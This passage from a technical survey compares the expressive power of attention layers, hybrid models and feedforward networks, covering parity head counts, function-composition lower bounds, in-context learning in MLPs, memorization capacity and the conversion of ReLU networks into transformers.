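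In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) measure a task's difficulty only by the number of heads it needs. Their transformer has one attention layer and no feedforward layers. It reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1 by comparing two linear functions of the attention output. They prove that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, even with unlimited embedding dimension and precision.

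The case of one head and two bits shows why. The head's contribution to the decision is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums of terms that depend on one bit each. The denominator is positive, so only the numerator F affects the sign. Since F is a function of the first bit plus a function of the second,

$$F(0,0)-F(0,1)-F(1,0)+F(1,1)=0 .$$

Parity requires F to be negative for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and not negative for the other two inputs. The left side would then be positive, which is a contradiction.

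With k heads, multiplying by all the denominators gives a polynomial whose terms each have k factors, so no term can depend on all k + 1 bits. Every term therefore cancels when we multiply the polynomial's value at each input by that input's parity sign (+1 or −1) and add up the results.

The matching construction uses the number of ones, c. Head j has the denominator c + j, and the designer chooses its numerator so that the total changes sign each time c increases by 1. For two bits, two heads can produce

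$$13+\frac{36}{c+1}-\frac{96}{c+2},$$

which equals 1, −1 and 1 for c = 0, 1 and 2.

Parity needs far fewer heads than most functions. Rajaraman and colleagues show that 2ⁿ heads suffice for every function of n bits, and that almost all functions need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n². For 30 bits, 2ⁿ/n² is more than a million, compared with 30 heads for parity. The lower bound comes from counting sign patterns, as in the VC bound of Yang and colleagues. With about kn variables, k heads can produce at most about 2^{kn²} different functions, apart from a constant in the exponent, while there are 2^{2ⁿ} functions of n bits.

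A feedforward network needs far fewer units than this for parity. The tent function described earlier takes two ReLU units, and applying it ten times to c/1,024 gives the parity of up to 1,024 bits, so a flattened network can compute it with ten layers of two units. A transformer needs n heads for parity only if it has no feedforward layers. An ordinary transformer can average the bits with one head and then compute the parity from c with a token-wise network.

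Most functions require a large feedforward network. To represent every function of n bits, the network must have a VC dimension of 2ⁿ, so at a fixed depth it needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n parameters.

Rajaraman and colleagues use the same cancellation to show that one layer with k heads cannot follow a chain of k + 1 look-ups through a sequence when each look-up depends on the result of the previous one.

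### Composing two functions

The basic chain of this kind is function composition. The input lists the values of two functions, g and f, at n points each, followed by a query x. The output is f(g(x)). For example, finding the birthplace of someone's father requires looking up the father in one table and then his birthplace in another.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that one attention layer cannot do this reliably if

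$$n\log_2 n > H(m+1)p .$$

Suppose one person holds the table of f, and another holds x and may even know g(x). The scores between the query and the tokens of f depend on x but not on g(x), so the first person can compute them without knowing which entry matters. The first person contributes only m + 1 numbers per head, and these must encode all n values of f.

With 1,000 entries per table, this takes 9,966 bits. A head with m = 128 and 16-bit numbers provides 2,064 bits, so at least five heads are necessary. The bound limits a layer with 96 such heads only when each table has more than about 14,000 entries. If a layer has R bits too few, its probability of error is at least R/(3n log₂ n), and arguments of this kind can improve the bound by at most a constant factor.

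Kozachinskiy and colleagues extend the limitation to infinite precision, again with an unspecified exponent. Two-layer transformers avoid it because the first layer can look up g(x) and the second can use the result as a query. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also study the composition of relations, which asks whether some intermediate item links one item to another, as when two people have a friend in common. They know of no solution to this task with a constant number of ordinary layers, but one layer of Strassen attention is enough.

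These bounds do not favour feedforward networks. The first layer of a flattened network must carry the same n log₂ n bits about f, because its weights on the table of f cannot depend on g(x). This requirement remains however deep the network is, while a transformer needs only one more layer to become narrow again.

### Longer chains

The two-person argument does not work for a transformer with several layers, because tokens can exchange information and use it in their next queries. Chen and colleagues proved the first lower bound for this case that does not rely on an unproved conjecture. It applies to decoders, in which a token attends only to earlier tokens. Most language models use this kind of transformer.

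Their task is a chain of L functions. Each step applies the next function to the previous result and to a new part of the query. A decoder with L layers cannot solve it if

$$Hmp\le N^{2^{-4L}},$$

whereas L + 1 layers can, with one head per layer and an embedding dimension that grows only like a power of log N.

The input lists the functions in reverse order and ends with the query. The tokens of the last function therefore come first, so they receive no information about the earlier steps of the computation. They also form by far the longest part of the input, so the later tokens can collect only a small share of their contents.

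After each layer, the proof constructs a large collection of possible versions of the remaining functions that the later tokens cannot distinguish, because all of them have sent exactly the same messages so far. Each layer reduces the collection, but after L layers it still contains two versions of the last function that require different answers. The final token has received the same information in both cases, so its output is the same and must be wrong for at least one of them.

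The bound is extremely weak as a limit on real models. With two layers, it excludes only transformers with Hmp below N^{1/256}, which is 1.06 for a million tokens. Excluding Hmp = 1,000 would require a sequence of 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. The theorem proves that extra depth can save an exponential amount of width on long enough sequences, but it doesn't show that this happens at any length a model will encounter.

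Chen and colleagues also describe two ways to avoid needing L + 1 layers. If every token can attend to the whole sequence, the model can combine steps in parallel, first into chains of two, then four, then eight. A chain of 64 functions then takes at most 13 layers instead of 65. Alternatively, a one-layer decoder can output each intermediate result as a new token and use it in the next look-up.

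The theorem covers only transformers. A flattened network of width proportional to N can use gates to perform the look-ups one after another, so it can succeed where a narrow L-layer decoder fails. But it is much wider than that decoder, and a flattened network as narrow as the (L + 1)-layer decoder fails at any depth.

### Replacing some attention layers

Many recent language models are hybrids, which replace most full attention layers with recurrent or linear attention layers that need less compute. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* that these layers cannot make up for missing full layers in the chain task. A hybrid with L − 1 full layers, each followed by 2^{3L²} linear ones, fails if Hmp is at most N^{2^{−4L−2}}. For L = 2, a hybrid with one full layer and 4,096 linear layers fails within this bound, while three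 full layers suffice.

The memory limit on recurrent networks also applies to linear attention layers. Ye (2026), in *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms*, shows that a network of L such layers needs LHm(m + 1)p ≥ n log₂ n for a single look-up in a table of n entries, so adding layers helps only in proportion to their number. The bound for hybrids is even weaker at practical lengths than the one for ordinary decoders, since the exponent for L = 2 is 1/1,024. The hybrid bound also does not settle the case of exactly L full layers.

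*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) gives a much stronger bound for a single hybrid block, which contains one full attention layer and several recurrent layers. For the block to compose two functions on n inputs, the product of its width, precision and number of layers after attention must be at least of order √n. Letting each token in the later layers reread a few of the stored tokens with the highest attention scores doesn't help, because a high score for the original query does not identify the token that the second look-up needs.

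They therefore select candidates for the later layers over r hops. For each token, the block finds the tokens with the highest attention scores, then the highest-scoring tokens for those, and so on. Later layers attend only to this small set. Such a block can compose r functions at constant width and depth, with logarithmic precision, but composing r + 1 functions again requires a size of at least order n^{1/(r+1)}. In experiments with one to four hops, trained blocks were almost perfectly accurate on chains of up to r functions and did poorly on longer ones. The existing hybrids they tested did poorly with more than one function.

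The √n bound applies to one block, but real models stack many. The bound matters mainly for how many full attention layers a hybrid needs. None of these results on hybrids includes a feedforward network.

Ye and colleagues also revisit pair matching with sparse attention, which compresses blocks of B tokens into single summaries and reads only a few blocks in full. One such layer needs Hmp of at least order B log N, whereas full attention can do the task with m = 3 and about log N bits of precision. A matching number may be in any block, so the summaries have to record what each block contains.

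### Two layers against one

In the chain task, each layer performs one look-up. Depth also helps when there is no chain, only too many pairs to compare. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, use the target

$$\min_{s,t}\;2\,(1+x_s\cdot x_t),$$

where the minimum runs over all pairs of tokens. For vectors of length 1, this is the squared length of x_s + x_t, so the task is to find how close any two tokens come to pointing in opposite directions.

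With two layers, each token first finds its own best partner, and the second layer selects the best of these N results. One head per layer with embedding dimension 6 is enough, and the number of parameters grows only like 1/ε. A single layer compares the final output token with every other token, but it never compares those tokens with each other. Its number of parameters must grow at least like ε^{−k}, where

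$$k=\frac{N-2H}{H(m+1)+1}-1 .$$

For N = 2,048 and one head of dimension 6, k is about 255. With eight heads of dimension 64, k falls to 2.9, so this separation also depends on the layer being very narrow compared with the sequence length.

The reason is that softmax attention is good at returning the token with the highest score and little else. The same researchers prove that one head needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with N/m to return the token with the second-highest score. Averaging several named tokens remains easy because those tokens share the highest score.

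A flattened feedforward network can calculate the minimum by approximating the inner product of every pair with the squaring units described earlier, then comparing the results two at a time. This takes on the order of N²d approximate products, so the network's size is polynomial in N and 1/ε. For long sequences, the network is far smaller than a single-layer transformer with one narrow head, but much larger than the two-layer transformer, which reuses the same few parameters for every pair.

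## Tasks on which feedforward networks keep up

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and usually attribute it to attention. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) tests whether attention is necessary by training transformers, flattened feedforward networks and MLP-Mixers on the same tasks and comparing them at equal training compute.

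Ilya Tolstikhin and colleagues introduced the MLP-Mixer for images in 2021. It has no attention, but it does share weights. In the simplified version that Tong and Pehlevan use, one layer computes, apart from constants,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Z\,X\,W).$$

X has one row per token, so W applies the same weights to every token, and Z mixes the tokens in the same way for every input. A Mixer layer is therefore a flattened layer with tied weights, in which unit (c, h) gives coordinate k of token t the weight Z_{ct}W_{kh}. With nine tokens of nine numbers each, 64 rows in Z and 512 columns in W, the layer has 32,768 units and 5,184 weights. An ordinary flattened layer with the same number of units has 2.7 million weights.

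### Regression from examples

In the first task, every input contains eight example points with eight coordinates each. The value of a point x is the inner product of x with a list of coefficients, plus a little noise, and the network must predict the value of a ninth point. The coefficients change with every input, so the network has to infer them from the examples. The best possible method is ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps the coefficients small.

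With enough compute, all three architectures came close to this optimum. With less compute, transformers did somewhat better, but the results overlapped widely. Tong and Pehlevan also trained the models on fixed pools of coefficient lists. All three architectures memorized small pools and switched to the general method for large ones, with the transformer switching at a somewhat smaller pool size than the other two.

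The flattened network quickly got worse as the number of examples in the input grew, and beyond 26 examples it failed to learn the task at all. The Mixer stayed near the optimum even for very long inputs. The transformer generally did too, although its results became less stable.

The flattened networks likely failed because they lack shared weights. The linear width bound does not explain the failure, because 26 examples and a query make only 243 numbers, and the networks had up to 2,048 units per layer. Ridge regression needs only the products x_a x_b of two coordinates and x_a y of a coordinate and the value, each summed over all examples. With eight coordinates, that makes 36 + 8 = 44 sums, however many examples there are. A network with shared weights can learn the 44 products once, but a flattened network has to learn them separately for each example. For 26 examples, that makes 1,144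 products, each of which takes several ReLU units to approximate. The task does not require input-dependent mixing, because fixed sums are enough.

### Classification and relations

For in-context classification, Tong and Pehlevan drew points from 2,048 clusters with 32 possible labels. Each input contained eight labelled examples, four from each of two clusters, and a query from one of those clusters. They tested the networks on new clusters and on old clusters with swapped labels to check that the networks used the examples instead of memorizing the clusters.

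Every architecture reached a loss near zero with enough compute, though the flattened network was slightly ahead when compute was low. Many flattened networks first plateaued at the loss they would get by guessing between the two labels in the input, then learned to choose the right one. Longer inputs hardly affected the flattened network on this task but slightly raised the Mixer's loss. Tong and Pehlevan do not explain why the flattened network performs well on long inputs here but not in regression.

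Flattened networks did better than transformers on three tasks that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations:

- In match-to-sample, the network receives five points on a circle and must choose the one closest to a query.
- In the sphere oddball task, it must find the one point out of six that lies away from a cluster.
- In the line oddball task, it must find the one point out of six that lies off a line.

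The flattened network had a large advantage on the first two tasks and a small one on the third. It also performed better after changes made once training was over, such as a circle of a different radius. However, no architecture did well on match-to-sample when the points were in clockwise order during training and in random order during the test.

Tong and Pehlevan also built a network that receives only inner products between points. It was the most efficient network on the first two tasks but failed on the line task until they added two more layers. Building a comparison of tokens into an architecture therefore helps only if the task requires that comparison.

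These results show that in-context learning does not require attention. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) supports this with a proof that, under suitable assumptions, feedforward ReLU networks can reach the best possible rate of convergence for in-context classification. But neither finding conflicts with the bound for sparse averaging, as the input sizes show.

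| Task | Tokens | Numbers in the input | Units per layer in the flattened networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 9 | 81 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Classification | 17 | 136 | 64 to 1,024 |
| Match-to-sample | 6 | 12 | 4 to 256 |
| Oddball tasks | 6 | 12 | 4 to 256 |

The bound requires a flattened network to have roughly as many units as the input has numbers. For inputs of six or seventeen tokens, that is few units, and the larger networks in every row have several times as many. Because the bound grows with N, it is restrictive only when N is large, so success at these lengths can't contradict it. Each of these tasks also has only one answer per input, whereas sparse averaging has N.

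The training data were also unlimited, which Tong and Pehlevan expect to favour the flattened network. They suggest that transformers might do much better when data are scarce.

They also found a task on which dividing the input into tokens makes a transformer less efficient. The network receives a vector of 64 numbers and must compute a fixed linear function of it. A transformer that treated each number as a token needed far more compute than a feedforward network. Larger tokens reduced the gap. It nearly disappeared when the whole vector was a single token, because the transformer is then almost identical to a feedforward network.

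### Relations between unfamiliar symbols

Enric Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved in 2023 that feedforward networks trained by gradient descent cannot apply a relation, such as whether two symbols are the same, to symbols absent from training. In their proof, each symbol has its own input at each position. If A and B are both new, swapping their inputs at the second position turns AA into AB. Nothing in training distinguishes the swapped inputs, so the network gives AA and AB the same answer on average.

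Tong and Pehlevan avoid this impossibility result by using the same embedding matrix, which turns a symbol into a vector, at both positions. Swapping A and B then affects both positions and turns AA into BB, which has the same correct answer. In their experiment, a feedforward network trained on half of the symbols was almost perfect on the other half once there were more than about 4,096 symbols. The proof thus depends on the two positions not sharing input weights.

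### Fixed mixing in longer sequences

The Mixer does well on long regression inputs, but its first layer still takes fixed weighted sums of the data, so the width bound for sparse averaging applies to it. On data of d numbers per token, W has rank at most d, and the rank of the whole layer is the product of the ranks of Z and W. For this product to reach Nd/2, Z needs at least N/2 rows. With 2,048 tokens, that is 1,024 rows and about 2.1 million mixing weights. A dense flattened layer of the minimum width has 8.6 billion weights. Weight sharing therefore greatly reduces the number of weights, but the required width still grows with N.

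Tests on language show a similar pattern. The fixed-mixing model gMLP, also from 2021, predicted masked words as well as a transformer but did worse on tasks that require relating two sentences, according to *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026). It matched the transformer on those tasks after its designers added a small single-head attention unit.

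In *Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models*, Badger and Roland (2026) made the mixing weight between two tokens depend only on the distance between them. For N tokens, each mixing matrix then takes about N numbers instead of N², and a fast Fourier transform can apply it in time proportional to N log N. They trained language models on a 10-billion-token dataset, with contexts of 512 and 1,024 tokens. At equal compute and memory, their model reached a lower loss than Hyena, Mamba 2 and attention restricted to a window of recent tokens, but not a lower loss than the transformer.

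Badger and Roland's model, which uses fixed mixing, outperforms Mamba 2, which mixes tokens in a way that depends on the input, so input-dependent mixing does not always beat fixed mixing. They attribute their model's advantage to retaining more information about the input, and report that it copies text nearly as well as models whose compute grows quadratically with context length. But their context of 1,024 tokens is short for a language model, and their results do not show whether the advantage lasts at much greater lengths.

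Models with fixed mixing can even learn faster than models with attention if the relevant positions never change. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to read 16 random bits and output 16 new ones, each the parity of three input bits whose positions stayed fixed throughout training. An MLP-Mixer learned this task about ten times as efficiently as a transformer. The transformer learned it almost at once when the researchers added the correct pattern to its attention scores, so the transformer's difficulty was in finding the positions. They observed the Mixer's advantage only on this task.

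The part of attention that computes the scores may not need training. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), transformers whose query and key matrices kept their random initial values were still competitive at language modelling. They also formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The scores in such a model still depend on the tokens, so the result is not evidence against the need for input-dependent mixing. The experiments also suggest that attention mainly handles reasoning from the context, while the token-wise layers do most of the memorizing.

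### Storing arbitrary labels

Attention can save little on memorization. Suppose a network has to store n sequences, each with an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels, and each requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least n bits in any architecture.

A network can store these bits in a few very precise weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that about √n parameters are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, to memorize n points that are not too close together. For a million points, that is roughly a thousand parameters with a thousand bits each. If the depth is limited to L layers, the count rises to about n/L. They also proved that weights this precise are necessary when the number of parameters grows more slowly than n.

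Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) showed earlier, in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, that a three-layer network needs a width of about √n to memorize n examples. Two hidden layers of that width have about n weights between them, so the result lowers the number of units needed but not the number of parameters.

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that transformers also need about √n parameters to memorize one label for each of n sequences, almost regardless of the sequence length N. About √(nN) parameters are enough to memorize a separate label for every token. The paper also proves that this many are necessary if attention gives all its weight to the highest score, but whether softmax attention needs as many is an open question.

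Their construction needs only one attention layer:

1. A token-wise network turns each token into a single number.
2. The attention layer averages these numbers with equal weights. The token-wise network is chosen so that different sequences have different averages.
3. A second token-wise network looks up the label that belongs to the average.

The second step needs few parameters because n sequences can be told apart by counting how often at most n distinct tokens occur. The model has width 14 and depth about √n. Its attention only takes a plain average, so the result also holds for pooled networks. Kajitsuka and Sato suggest that the real advantages of attention may lie in training and generalization.

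Transformers still have an advantage in parameter count over flattened networks, which need Nd parameters just to read N tokens of dimension d. With N = 2,048 and d = 64, this is 131,072 parameters, compared with the roughly √n = 1,000 a transformer needs to memorize a million sequences. For a trillion sequences, √n is a million, and the parameters needed to read the input matter much less. Those Nd parameters can all belong to one unit, because a single weighted sum can give n particular sequences n different values. Memorization therefore creates no gap in width. Sparse averaging requires many units in a flattened network because the network must distinguish all possible data rather than n stored examples.

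Under other assumptions, the number of parameters needed grows linearly with n instead of as √n. If the points may be arbitrarily close together, a feedforward network needs at least (n − 1)/2 parameters, according to earlier work that Kajitsuka and Sato cite. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that transformers need about n parameters for some sets of n sequences, even if they write out intermediate steps before answering. At a fixed precision of p bits per weight, the count is at least n/p.

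The amount a trained transformer can memorize also grows linearly with its number of parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorized synthetic sequences up to a limit that rose smoothly with model size. More data did not raise that limit.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the smallest width at which a model could store all of them. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, this width grew only logarithmically. For 49,920 facts it was 19, and the attention and token-wise layers together had 4,617 parameters.

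However, the model also has an embedding table with one vector per entity. In this experiment the number of entities grew with the number of facts, and at the largest size the table held 99 per cent of all parameters. When the table is included, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter at every size from 1,560 facts upwards. The logarithmic width leaves out the embedding table, which is the fastest-growing part of the model, just as it leaves out the look-up table in the sparse averaging construction. When Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 144, the necessary width rose from 6 to 46.

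Their measurements also depended heavily on how they trained the networks. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75. A measured scaling law may therefore reflect the tuning as well as what the architecture can do.

### A gap caused by the activation function

A large gap in width can appear even when neither network uses attention. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) compares two kinds of two-layer network on the task of adding N whole numbers between 0 and M − 1 and returning the remainder after division by M. Both receive only the number of times each value occurs, so each shares weights across positions and mixes tokens in a fixed way. They differ only in whether their hidden units apply a ReLU or a sine.

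Two sine units are enough for any length. If s is the ordinary sum, they compute sin(2πs/M) and cos(2πs/M), and the output layer combines these to give each possible answer ℓ the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-\ell)}{M}.$$

This score is highest when ℓ is the correct remainder. Adding a constant π/2 to the input of a sine turns it into a cosine. If the length is fixed at N, the network does not need a separate constant, because each token can contribute π/(2N).

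A ReLU network needs at least (N − M)/(M + 2) units, or 170 for N = 2,048 and M = 10. As N zeros are changed to ones, one at a time, the sum rises from 0 to N and the correct answer cycles repeatedly through 0 to M − 1. Each ReLU unit can bend the scores only once along this path. Between bends, every score changes linearly, so an answer that stops having the highest score cannot have it again. Each straight stretch can therefore cover at most M consecutive sums, and the number of units must grow roughly like N/M.

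The gap depends on depth as well as the activation function. When M = 2, the task is parity, and a deeper ReLU network needs only two units per layer to compute it.

Huang and Li then trained the networks on lengths between 2 and 19 and tested them on lengths up to 811. With enough data, the sine networks remained almost perfect, while the ReLU networks fell to chance. One reason is that these ReLU networks had no constants in the first layer. Multiplying all the counts by some factor therefore multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the network gives the same answer for five ones as for seven ones, even though the correct answers differ when M = 10.

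Huang and Li found that a one-layer transformer also needed less data when its token-wise layer used sine units. A transformer and a feedforward network with different activation functions may therefore differ in width or sample complexity for reasons unrelated to attention. The linear width bound for sparse averaging avoids this problem because it holds for any activation function.

### Turning ReLU networks into transformers

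If feedforward networks handle some tasks well, a transformer might need to be much larger on those tasks. Two constructions from 2026 limit this disadvantage by converting any ReLU network into a transformer. They use the fact that a sharp softmax can select a maximum, and ReLU(t) is the maximum of t and 0. Suppose that attention chooses between two tokens with the values t and 0 and the scores λt and 0. Its output is

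$$\frac{t}{1+e^{-\lambda t}},$$

which differs from ReLU(t) by at most 0.28/λ. With λ = 100, the error is below 0.003.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Approximations from ReLUs*, convert a ReLU network of K layers and width w into a transformer with 3K attention layers and no token-wise feedforward layers. Its width and number of heads are both of order w. They can therefore reuse efficient ReLU networks already known for particular functions, such as multiplication and reciprocals, instead of a far larger general construction.

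The sharpness λ, however, grows like w^{K+1}. For three layers of width 100, weights and inputs of size at most 1, and an error of 0.01, the formula gives a λ of about 10¹² if the constants are 1. Such a number takes only about 40 bits to write down, but it makes the network very sensitive to small errors in its scores. The stated size also leaves out factors that grow as powers of N and d, so the conversion preserves the dependence on w but not necessarily the dependence on sequence length.

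Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, state these factors explicitly. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so a ReLU unit is a special case. Their transformer uses three layers for each maxout layer. The token-wise layers and one attention layer compute the linear functions of the whole sequence, and another attention layer selects the largest. The token-wise layer shares its weights across positions, but each position needs different ones. They therefore shift the tokens into separate regions of space, and the layer applies a different linear function in each region.

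Gu and colleagues describe the resulting transformer as similar in complexity to the original network, but the two are similar only in their number of nonzero weights. For a flattened ReLU network with N = 2,048, d = 64 and 131,072 units per layer, their formulas give a transformer with 262,272 heads and an embedding dimension of 395,521. This transformer is about three times as wide at each token as the flattened network is over the whole sequence.

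Copying the entire sequence into one token would take an embedding dimension of only Nd, or 131,072 here. The advantage of the new constructions is that attention does part of the computation, and in Hu and colleagues' construction it does all of it. *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* (2026) also converts feedforward networks into transformers, and uses the conversion to derive a quantitative result on which in-context learning tasks transformers can approximate.
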